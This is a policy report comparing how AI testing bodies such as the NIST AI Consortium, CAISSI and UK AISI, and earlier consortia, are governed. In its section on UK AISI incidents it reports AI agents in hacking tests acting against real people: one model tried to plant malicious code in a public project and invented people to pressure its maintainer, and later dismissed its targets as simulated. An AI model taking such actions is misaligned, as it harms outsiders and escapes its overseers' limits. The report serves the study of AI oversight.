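NIST also cut the number of areas in which it wants members to have expertise from 17 to 11. It removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming and two areas concerned with how people and society interact with AI, and added only security vulnerabilities. The October 2026 page omits the promise of "open and transparent" work but keeps the rest of the sentence, about providing a hub for interested parties.

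The consortium's work seems to have changed less than its labels. NIST said it would restart the group on chemical and biological security, and it planned another to help assess AI's risks. A new group will study misinformation, although the AI Action Plan directed NIST to delete references to misinformation from its main guidance on AI risk.

NIST's new aims for the consortium include promoting the use of American AI, which is a bigger problem for a body that develops measurements. This aim gives NIST a reason to prefer test methods that favor American models, even if individual members would rather have accurate ones. The consortium has published too little for anyone to check whether this has affected its work.

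### The six task groups

In May 2026 NIST announced six groups:

| Task group | What it is to do |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Draft a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Support a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in ARIA, an existing NIST evaluation programme |
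| AI evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the gaps and open questions in evaluation science and decide which matter most |
| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| AI documentation cards | Write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
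| Chemical and biological security | Share ideas on measuring and evaluating AI in these fields |

The first group will write what NIST calls a zero draft, an early version of a standard. NIST publishes an outline, invites comments, and then writes and revises a full text with outside contributors. It then gives the text to a standards organisation, which puts it through its own process. NIST had released outlines on testing and documentation before it announced the groups, so two of the groups had an outline to start from.

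These two groups should produce documents that outsiders can read and criticise. The chemical and biological group could do its job entirely in private, and some secrecy is reasonable there.

BENGAL's partner is IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The group aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Like any buyer, an agency that plans to depend on a model has good reason to look for its faults, but it may be less willing to publish them because an adversary could exploit them.

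No group is devoted to whether models can break into computer networks. CAISSI tests that itself.

In 2023 NIST planned for the consortium to help assess "test systems and prototypes", but only to inform later measurement work. NIST stresses that it "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Its staff score models in other programmes, including the AI Technology Evaluation that Nextgov/FCW covered. This separation makes it easier for rivals to talk frankly, because members do not risk a bad score by taking part.

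It offers less protection against method capture. The smoking machine's settings misled smokers decades after industry researchers chose them. A task group could likewise agree on a weak test of dangerous abilities without scoring any models. Members' products would later benefit if CAISI or a standards organisation adopted the test.

It is also hard to tell whether the groups are active. In the Federal Register in May, NIST (2026) described the consortium's research as ongoing. Two months later it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had mostly stopped. The membership page, which NIST updated in October, has no news of meetings, new members or results. This leaves the August restart unconfirmed, but it is weak evidence that the restart failed, because the page is meant for applicants.

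### Joining, and who may take part

Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA, the usual contract between a federal laboratory and its outside partners. They agree to contribute expertise, data, models, products, or practical support such as computing infrastructure and meeting space. If the law prevents an organisation from signing a CRADA, NIST may offer it a different agreement.

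NIST considers complete applications, including those from foreign organisations, in the order they arrive, and expects to review new ones about twice a year. The first-come rule makes it harder for NIST to favour friendly applicants. But NIST also screens every applicant under internal procedures that its public guidance does not describe, so a rejected organisation would have trouble showing that the decision was unfair.

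Only organisations can join the consortium, and each must name in its contract everyone who takes part, even someone who helps only briefly or informally. A new colleague can't take part until NIST returns a signed amendment. These rules let NIST keep track of who has seen confidential or dangerous material, but they also make it slow to bring in a specialist for one difficult question, and they exclude experts with no organisation behind them. Genome in a Bottle, another consortium that NIST hosts, lets anyone attend its workshops.

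Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but NIST told them they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. An organisation that had joined to work on AI safety therefore had to agree to a purpose that no longer mentioned safety or, presumably, leave. The amendment also contained the new limits on what members could say.

### What members may say in public

*AI Consortium FAQs*, which NIST published in July 2026, explains the limits on what members may say publicly. The paragraph NIST approved for members to use states that the member is working with NIST in the consortium to develop ways of measuring AI, and that NIST does not endorse any product or service. Members may not add to this paragraph, and NIST will "take appropriate action" if it learns that they have. Members may share information about NIST's AI work on social media only if NIST has already published it.

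A member that wants to publish an opinion piece must send the draft to the consortium's staff, who arrange with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear" it. NIST gave no separate rule for scientific papers or testimony to Congress. It also did not say whether the rule covers an article about AI policy that never mentions the consortium.

NIST has good reason to control the use of its name. Clearview AI advertised its NIST face recognition ranking, and an AI company could use consortium membership to suggest that the government had approved its model. A ban on implied endorsements would address that risk, but the consortium's rule goes much further because it also covers criticism.

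Suppose a task group proposes a documentation template that lets developers leave out safety tests their models failed. A non-profit in the group objects but loses the argument. Taken literally, the rule stops the non-profit from telling the public what happened. It could write an article, but NIST would review the article before publication and would be one of the parties criticised. NIST might readily clear such articles, but a member could not count on that.

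Earlier consortia and standards projects had more room for dissent. LSI Logic and Micron could complain publicly about SEMATECH when they left it. Two Microsoft employees described the possible back door in Dual EC at an open conference, without NIST's permission. The Health Effects Institute's researchers can submit their findings to a journal without the institute's input.

Members of the AI consortium seem to have spoken more freely in 2024. BABL AI's article about the December meeting named the employee who attended and described the event. A similar article today would go well beyond the approved paragraph.

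### Who pays, who decides and who can publish

Members contribute mainly in kind. NIST mentioned no fee in the founding notice, whereas SEMATECH charged its members at least $1 million a year. If a developer left, the consortium would lose that developer's staff and data, but it would not lose half its budget. The Health Effects Institute would, if either of its sponsors withdrew.

Federal law does not let a laboratory pay its partners under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so members have to fund their own staff time. If each task group took up one working day a week, joining all six would require 1.2 full-time employees. A large technology company could easily spare them, but a non-profit with five researchers would give up almost a quarter of its capacity. It would probably choose one group and leave the rest to better-funded members, who would do most of the drafting.

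NIST chooses the topics and tells applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". NIST's control makes it harder for developers to take over the agenda, but gives the White House a good deal of power over it. Developers can still influence NIST's later choices through the group that ranks the gaps in evaluation science.

Since nobody tests commercial models under the consortium, the most important measurement decisions are made by members and NIST staff when they write methods. The Health Effects Institute has a separate review committee, but NIST has not announced one to review these decisions. The public can comment on zero drafts, and standards organisations will examine them afterwards. Both checks are useful, though the X9 standards committee failed to stop Dual EC. Work from the intelligence project and the chemical and biological group may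 not go through either check.

The CRADA also contains the rules on intellectual property. NIST gives the template to qualifying applicants but leaves those rules out of its public FAQs. The law on CRADAs, which NIST cites as part of its authority for the consortium, allows a laboratory to withhold for up to five years any results that would count as trade secrets if a company had supplied them. This encourages companies to cooperate, but five years is longer than most AI models stay in use. NIST also tells applicants that members will get the complete list of activities, with goals and outcomes, but makes no such promise to the public.

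The consortium does not appear to have published anything that hurt a member. It has no product scores to release, so it could hurt one only indirectly, for instance through a template that required developers to report failed safety tests.

### Arguments for and against the design

The consortium's breadth is its main advantage. NIST recruited more than 200 organisations in 14 weeks, including direct competitors, their customers and some of their critics. Most would never have negotiated a research contract with one another. The consortium costs the government little because members pay their own staff.

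A consortium is a good way to agree on terms and templates. Suppose 20 developers sell models to the same 100 large customers, and each customer has its own questionnaire about testing. The developers have to fill in 2,000 forms, and the answers are hard to compare. With one shared template, each developer fills in one form, for a total of 20. This saves both sides work, so they have a reason to agree quickly.

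A template can also help when experts disagree about the right test. In the invented network intrusion test described earlier, the same model scored 12% with one attempt and no tools, and 48% with five attempts and tools. Rivals might argue for years about which set-up to prefer, but they could agree much sooner on a card that requires every developer to state the number of attempts, the tools and the token budget. Readers would then know that the 12% came from a test that even a dangerous model could easily fail.

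That only works if the card requires the right information. Developers might argue that the number of attempts is commercially sensitive, or that the form is already too long. If they won, customers would receive an official-looking card that omitted the most important fact. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, the AI consortium has no separate reviewers to publish an objection, and a member who noticed the omission could not freely point it out. Public commenters on the draft might still catch it, but they would have to do so without knowing what the members had discussed.

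Changes of government are a separate difficulty. An elected administration is entitled to set new priorities for a federal laboratory, and some of the 2023 topics had little to do with measurement. But measurement projects often need many years. Genome in a Bottle has worked on the same basic problem since 2012, under presidents of both parties, and its later answer keys corrected serious gaps in the early ones. The AI consortium held its first in-person meeting less than a year after it started, and NIST planned to resume its work in earnest only 20 months after that. A university deciding whether to lend a researcher to a task group for three years can't be sure that the group, or its subject, will survive the next election.

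## CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute: governments that test models themselves

The NIST AI Consortium helps to write test methods but does not evaluate commercial products. Two government bodies, CAISSI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), evaluate them with their own staff. Neither has members, and each developer makes a separate agreement with the institute, so companies have no working group in which they could vote for an easy test. But a company that dislikes its results can refuse to supply its next model.

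### What developers lend, and can take back

A road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it without asking the manufacturer, but nobody can buy an AI model before its release. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can pay to use it, but usually only on the developer's servers and with the developer's safety filters running.

UK AISI's agreements give it more access. It tests some models before release, and as a "trusted testing partner" it can switch off the filters that block hacking requests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In a hypothetical example, a model can solve 48 of 100 hacking tasks, but its filters block 30 of those 48. A tester with ordinary access would score it at 18%. That score describes the model as the public gets it, but not what it could do for someone who stole a copy or found a way past the filters.

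Early access also gives testers more time. If one full set-up takes four days to run, a tester with 30 days can try seven, while a tester with five days can try only one and is more likely to miss what the model can do.

Developers can withdraw the access they give. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, and that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. Unlike quitting the NIST consortium, ending a testing agreement removes the institute's access to the models it tests. A developer could also apply pressure without ending the agreement. It could deliver a model a week late, leave one filter on or withhold the model's private reasoning, and give a plausible security reason each time.

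### CAISSI loses its directors and stops publishing

CAISSI is part of NIST. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It leads a taskforce that tests models for national security risks. By May 2026 the taskforce included people from more than ten agencies. Its founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, which gives CAISSI the help of weapons scientists it could hardly afford to hire.

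The US center's own resources are small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. If each expert cost $250,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, the allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site The Information, says that around April Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.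 By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The public reports stopped during the same period. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an administration order to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

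Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help a hostile government choose which tasks to try it on. But this is a reason to withhold the details, not the score, which gives an attacker little help on its own. UK AISI published results on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's newest models in December, even though the British government also has an interest in security.

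Some people argue that closer ties to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports, and a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. I think this argument has some force. An office with $10 million and no permanent director is easy to ignore, and a warning that reaches the president's advisers in a day may do more good than a report on a website. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen at once. The president's advisers could be better informed while the public learns less, and outsiders would have no reports from which to judge.

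### The voluntary framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

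The non-profit Protect Democracy had by then sued for information (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. Despite this, Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

An executive order from June 2026 is probably the best public guide to the plan. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

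1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark for hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models reach the classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers to let it have those models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them.
4. The developers then release the models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners.

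The federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Outsiders would have to trust the agency, as they had to with the constants in Dual EC.

The federation proposes drawing assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. This deals with pressure from companies but does less about pressure from the government, because the centres already work for the agencies they would be checking.

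Participating developers presumably know at least some of the terms, while the public knows almost none. In NIST's face recognition programme, by contrast, anyone can read the method, but the developers can't see the photographs. Under the August framework, a company could argue for a lenient metric, and no independent researcher would be able to object.

### DualChem, a test built with a contractor

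CAISSI does some of its work with outside partners. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale and CAISSI had worked on it under a CRADA, the type of contract that consortium members sign. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale had experts curate the questions and people with doctoral-level training review them. Scale also tried the test on about 30 leading models, and it has kept the data private so that developers can't train on it.

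The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%. They often rated the severity of a question's possible misuse differently from experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question.

These scores measure how much chemistry the models know, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model would help a beginner do harm. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still be little help to someone who can find the same answers in a textbook. An uplift study measures that help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search.

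Scale is in a better position to test models fairly than the companies that sell them. But it also sells testing to the private sector, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. A contractor hoping for more government work has a reason to report that the first test found a problem worth further study. CAISSI could check for this by having another team grade a sample of the answers. Scale also announced the results itself, months after CAISSI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing on leading models.

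### UK AISI's money and publications

UK AISI opened in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Companies pay more than the institute does, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government. In an early account of its work, the institute described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

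The UK AI Security Institute publishes often. Its blog page, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists three posts dated between 23 and 26 October 2026, two of them on biological AI tools. For some tests, the institute releases its methods along with its findings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives both for tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. The models tested included a pre-release version of an Anthropic model.

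An institute can publish many reports and still leave out the awkward cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Readers of the blog can't tell how many pre-release tests it ran, or which results it gave only to the developer. A public register of every test, whether or not a report followed, would let them count the unreported ones. Drug researchers adopted trial registers for much the same reason.

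### Two reports that included the institute's own errors

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking tests, and had run seven models on them 122 times in all. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools.

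In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, though it said several attempts came close to succeeding.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
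|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Most of the 17 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Because the actions were not independent, the gap between 21% and 3% is a poor guide to how the two models would compare elsewhere.

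The institute's account, published in August, lists several of its own failings. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. The test had no live monitoring, and the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. The institute also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

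Some of this would have come out anyway, because the maintainer had seen the code and the institute had to contact GitHub, the site that hosted it. Disclosing the faulty prompts and the missing monitor is stronger evidence of openness, since no outsider could have found them. The report is generous to the institute in places, calling the episode "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although the test was meant to compare two ranges and a general security alarm caught the problem.

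In October the institute followed up with a blog post, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and a technical report. Its researchers had recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved in similar ways. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Otherwise, developers might dismiss any bad result as a model playing along with a test.

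The other report, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came out on 1 December and describes a harder range with stronger defences and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than intended, that nobody was defending the network, and that it had turned off the models' safeguards.

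The July error made the task seem harder than it was, and the December error made the task easier. A reader who knew only the December headline would probably overestimate the models' chances against a well-run company. The December error does not explain the difference between the new models and GPT-5.6 Sol if all three started with the same advantage.

Publishing the result also lost the institute little goodwill, because it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models' hacking ability. A finding that a developer had rated its model too low would test the institute's independence more. The July incident is better evidence of independence, since 17 of the 19 actions came from a model made by a company whose cooperation the institute needs. Anthropic did not dispute that the incident happened, and it published its own analysis.

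### Three institutes test one model

The British and American institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other eight members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

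Before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial that resembles sending the same vial of DNA to three laboratories. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, so no developer had to grant access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two public benchmarks, one of school mathematics and the other of reading comprehension:

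| Institute | Mathematics | Reading comprehension | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes resolved most of the disagreement between their mathematics scores. They exchanged code and read one another's transcripts. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. After they fixed these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

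The reading scores are harder to reconcile because nobody had made a mistake. The test uses an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives). If the correct answer has six words, and the model gives four words of which three are right, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.60. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one. Each team reported a margin of error of only 0.3 or 0.4 points, which covers chance variation but not the effect of having another competent team write the prompt.

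Network members suggested registering methods in advance and publishing the range of scores across different set-ups. They also discussed a 14-language test that only the American institute had run. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated its ability in other languages.

This was an easy case for cooperation. The model was public, the benchmarks were old, and no result could have delayed a product. The institutes' scores on school arithmetic still differed by several points at first, even though their experts met every week. When one institute tests an unreleased model alone, nobody can notice that kind of error.

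### The July 2026 best practice document

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2.

The most useful distinction in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is between grading and prompting. To compare models fairly, testers should always grade answers the same way, but they may prompt models differently to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. They should record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score. A developer that quietly tried 50 prompts and reported only the best result would fail this requirement, even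 if the score was accurate.

The guidance also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to measure whatever is easy to score, and advises them to check a sample of the grades against human judgement.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It does not cover red-teaming, AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, building new tests, or interpreting results. Zero Energy is an agent test, so the guidance does not fully cover the institute's most alarming recent result, and a minister could not use it to interpret such a result. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

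Members published companion papers on some of the gaps. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but accepts that testers should hold back dangerous material. The French institute advises testers with little money to ask first which decision a result would change.

The network could also make it harder for one government to suppress a finding. If CAISSI can't publish a result, UK AISI might publish its own findings on the same model. That works only if the developer gives both institutes access, and a company that wanted the results kept private could give access only to the more secretive institute.

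### Access, careers and ministers

In-house testing gives companies less influence than they have in a consortium. Developers do not vote on UK AISI's methods, and the institute has published results that embarrassed one of them. But companies and governments can still apply pressure in other ways.

*Access.* The institute's dependence on developers is well documented, but any effect on its results is not. It published the July incident and went on working with Anthropic and OpenAI. Subtler effects, such as a decision not to propose a test that a developer would resent, would be hard to see from outside. The December report covered only OpenAI's models, and the institute said it expected to test other companies' models later. Until it does, nobody can use the range to compare OpenAI's models with the latest from Anthropic or Google. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes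 the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Legal powers would reduce its need for developers' goodwill, but it might lose some of that goodwill by asking for them.

People who can run these tests can usually earn more at the companies whose models they test, and staff move in both directions. Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Neither move shows bias, and an institute that refused to hire from developers would lose people who know how the models work. But a tester who hopes to work at a company may hesitate to criticize its models in a report. Waiting periods before testers could take such jobs would reduce this risk, though they would also make recruitment somewhat harder.

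OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. The request is only weak evidence of how much scrutiny the company wants. A company that wanted none would be unlikely to make it, but OpenAI might prefer a single friendly federal tester to a regulator with the power to stop a release.

The strongest evidence of interference involves political leaders, and most of it is American: a director gone within days, a reported order to stop publishing, and a framework that the White House will not release. In Britain, the October budget package that gave UK AISI another £120 million also announced a separate biosecurity laboratory, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits do not go to UK AISI, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But ministers who are counting on them have a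 reason to avoid a quarrel with the two firms whose models the institute tests most prominently.

So far the government has let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) speak publicly. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the letter also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and released it. The warning suited him, because he wanted AI on the agenda of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A letter criticising his own policy would have been a better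 test of whether the institute can speak freely. UK AISI sits inside a government department, as CAISSI does, and a less sympathetic minister could probably stop its reports too.

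## Which governance features went with trusted results, and what they imply for AI

UK AISI can publish awkward results because ministers have so far let it, whereas the Health Effects Institute can because its rules keep sponsors out of the decision to publish. The table below answers the opening section's six questions for each case and lists NIST's two measurement programmes separately.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who measures | Who reviews | Who can block publication | Results that hurt a funder or participant |
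|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Members and the Defense Department, about half each | Members | Its staff, many on loan from members | GAO and paid auditors | The consortium and its members | None known |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and the car industry | The institute, after consulting sponsors | Outside researchers | A separate committee | Neither sponsor | Yes, on both sides |
| Cigarette tar test | Government, then industry from 1987 | The FTC, using an industry method | A government laboratory, then an industry one | No standing reviewer | Companies kept their own research private | None from the test itself |
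| Kidney markers | Drug companies, with FDA money for C-Path | Companies, with requests from regulators | Mostly the companies | US and European regulators | The FDA published its review but restricted the raw files | Yes, mildly: a recheck cut KIM-1's lead |
| Genome in a Bottle | Federal agencies, plus contributions in kind | The consortium | NIST and many contributors | Volunteers, including developers | NIST, which releases the key | Yes: a new key exposed common errors |
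| Face recognition tests | Government | NIST | NIST | NIST | NIST | Yes, for named developers |
| Dual EC | Government and members of the X9 committee | The NSA, which supplied the method | The NSA generated the constants | X9 and NIST | The NSA, through secrecy | None: outsiders raised the alarm |
| NIST AI Consortium | Members in kind, plus NIST | NIST | Nobody tests commercial models | The public, for some drafts | NIST, which clears opinion pieces | None known |
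| CAISSI | Government | Government | Its staff and some contractors | No public reviewer | The White House | No recent public reports on leading models |
| UK AISI | Government | The institute | Its staff | Mostly the institute | Ministers, probably | Yes: the July 2026 incident |

The source of funding explains surprisingly little about which results were trusted. Industry helped pay for both the Health Effects Institute and the later cigarette tests, while the government ran the face recognition tests and supplied Dual EC.

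### Six features, and a case against each

Equal funding from two sides worked at the Health Effects Institute because the EPA and the carmakers feared opposite results. SEMATECH also got about half its money from the government, on a five-year plan. But the Defense Department wanted better American chips, as the members did, and left the research to them. When funding has a fixed term, a funder can punish a finding by not renewing. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, recommends several sources of income with legal protection for each. His partial model is the irrevocable $280 million trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post.

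The Health Effects Institute is also the best case for separating review from project selection, because its reviewers had no part in choosing the studies they criticise. Genome in a Bottle produced trusted results without this separation, but its developers could judge their own disagreements with the answer key only because a rival could check each disputed DNA letter.

Keeping industry members out of project selection also makes them value the results less, according to Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues (2021). This is one of 32 lessons in *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships*, their report for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They studied eight partnerships in depth and interviewed 54 people. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors can at least suggest topics.

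A duty to publish seems valuable in the face recognition programme, where it let buyers see which developers' software made more errors for some groups. But cigarette companies also published their tar readings, and doing so only spread a misleading number. Readers also need to know how the tester got a result, which is why the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the White House's undisclosed testing framework.

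Face recognition is the strongest case for having the tester hold the data. NIST kept its photographs secret from the companies under test but published its methods. With Dual EC, the NSA hid the origin of the constants from the people who had to rely on them, and that secrecy protected the fault.

Regulators reviewing the kidney markers had the power to reject the method, and they did reject the companies' preferred analysis. The FTC had similar power over the tar test, and NIST over Dual EC, but neither had enough experts in the subject. An agency needs staff who understand a method to make good use of the power to reject it.

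SEMATECH suggests that it helps to have members who gain from accuracy, but Dual EC is evidence against this, because companies that didn't want predictable keys still didn't block the method. One party's strong interest in a particular answer can outweigh the other members' general interest in accuracy, especially when the subject is technical and those members are busy.

In each of the five historical cases that earned trust, someone who stood to lose from a wrong answer could see enough of the work to challenge it, whether that was a buyer, a rival, a regulator or the other sponsor. Cigarette makers, by contrast, had no reason to challenge a test that made all their products look better than they were. Cryptographers did challenge Dual EC, but nothing forced NIST to act on their warning.

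### What seven cases can't show

This pattern comes from cases whose outcomes are already known, which makes patterns easy to find. Six features, each present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

A governance feature could easily seem to work by luck. Five of the seven cases turned out well. Suppose a useless feature was present in three of the seven. There are 35 ways to choose three cases from seven, and ten of those include only successes, so the feature has a 29% chance of appearing only in successful cases. With six such features, all independent, the chance that at least one appears only in successful cases is 87%.

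"Success" also means something different in each case. SEMATECH's members kept paying, the Health Effects Institute published findings that hurt its sponsors, and the kidney consortium won a regulator's approval. An organization could meet one of these standards and fail the others. The sample also leans towards famous cases, since consortia that produced nothing leave little to study.

### Evidence from 145 Japanese consortia

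*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) addresses a narrower question with a much larger sample. It uses data on about 145 research consortia that Japanese companies formed with some government involvement between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patent, and the two economists counted members' patents in those categories before, during and after the joint work. They also counted members' American patents, because a Japanese company would translate and refile only its more promising ideas.

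Companies that join consortia tend to be strong researchers anyway, and governments may favour fields that are already growing. Branstetter and Sakakibara therefore compared members with similar companies outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members' patents in a field rise from 100 to 126 a year while outsiders' rise from 100 to 120. The consortium's estimated effect is 5%, because 126 is 5% more than 120. Branstetter and Sakakibara also found an effect of roughly 5%, using American patents, in the version of their analysis closest to this method. One of their simpler models had implied that members filed nearly three times as many patents as comparable outsiders by the twelfth year.

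Members' advantage faded around the time most consortia ended and then grew again. Patents from the joint research often belonged to the consortium, so the economists suspect that companies withheld good ideas until they could patent them alone. An AI developer that discovered a weakness in its own model would have at least as good a reason not to tell a working group.

The economists then looked at which consortia did best. To measure how similar two companies' research was, they listed each company's patents by field and calculated

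*T* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* and *b* are the two lists. *T* is 1 if the companies divide their patents among fields in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no field in common. A company with three laser patents and four chip patents scores 24/25, or 0.96, against a company with four and three. To measure competition, they calculated the share of each company's product markets in which it met another member, using data on 591 markets.

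Consortia of technically similar companies produced more patents. This held in the strictest test, which compared the same company in different consortia and controlled for each consortium's unmeasured characteristics. Consortia whose members competed in the same markets generally produced fewer, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the strictest test, market overlap that was 0.17 higher (one standard deviation across consortia) went with about 7.5% fewer patents, and the margin of error included no effect. In a smaller sample, more overlap went with more patents, but that result wasn't statistically significant either.

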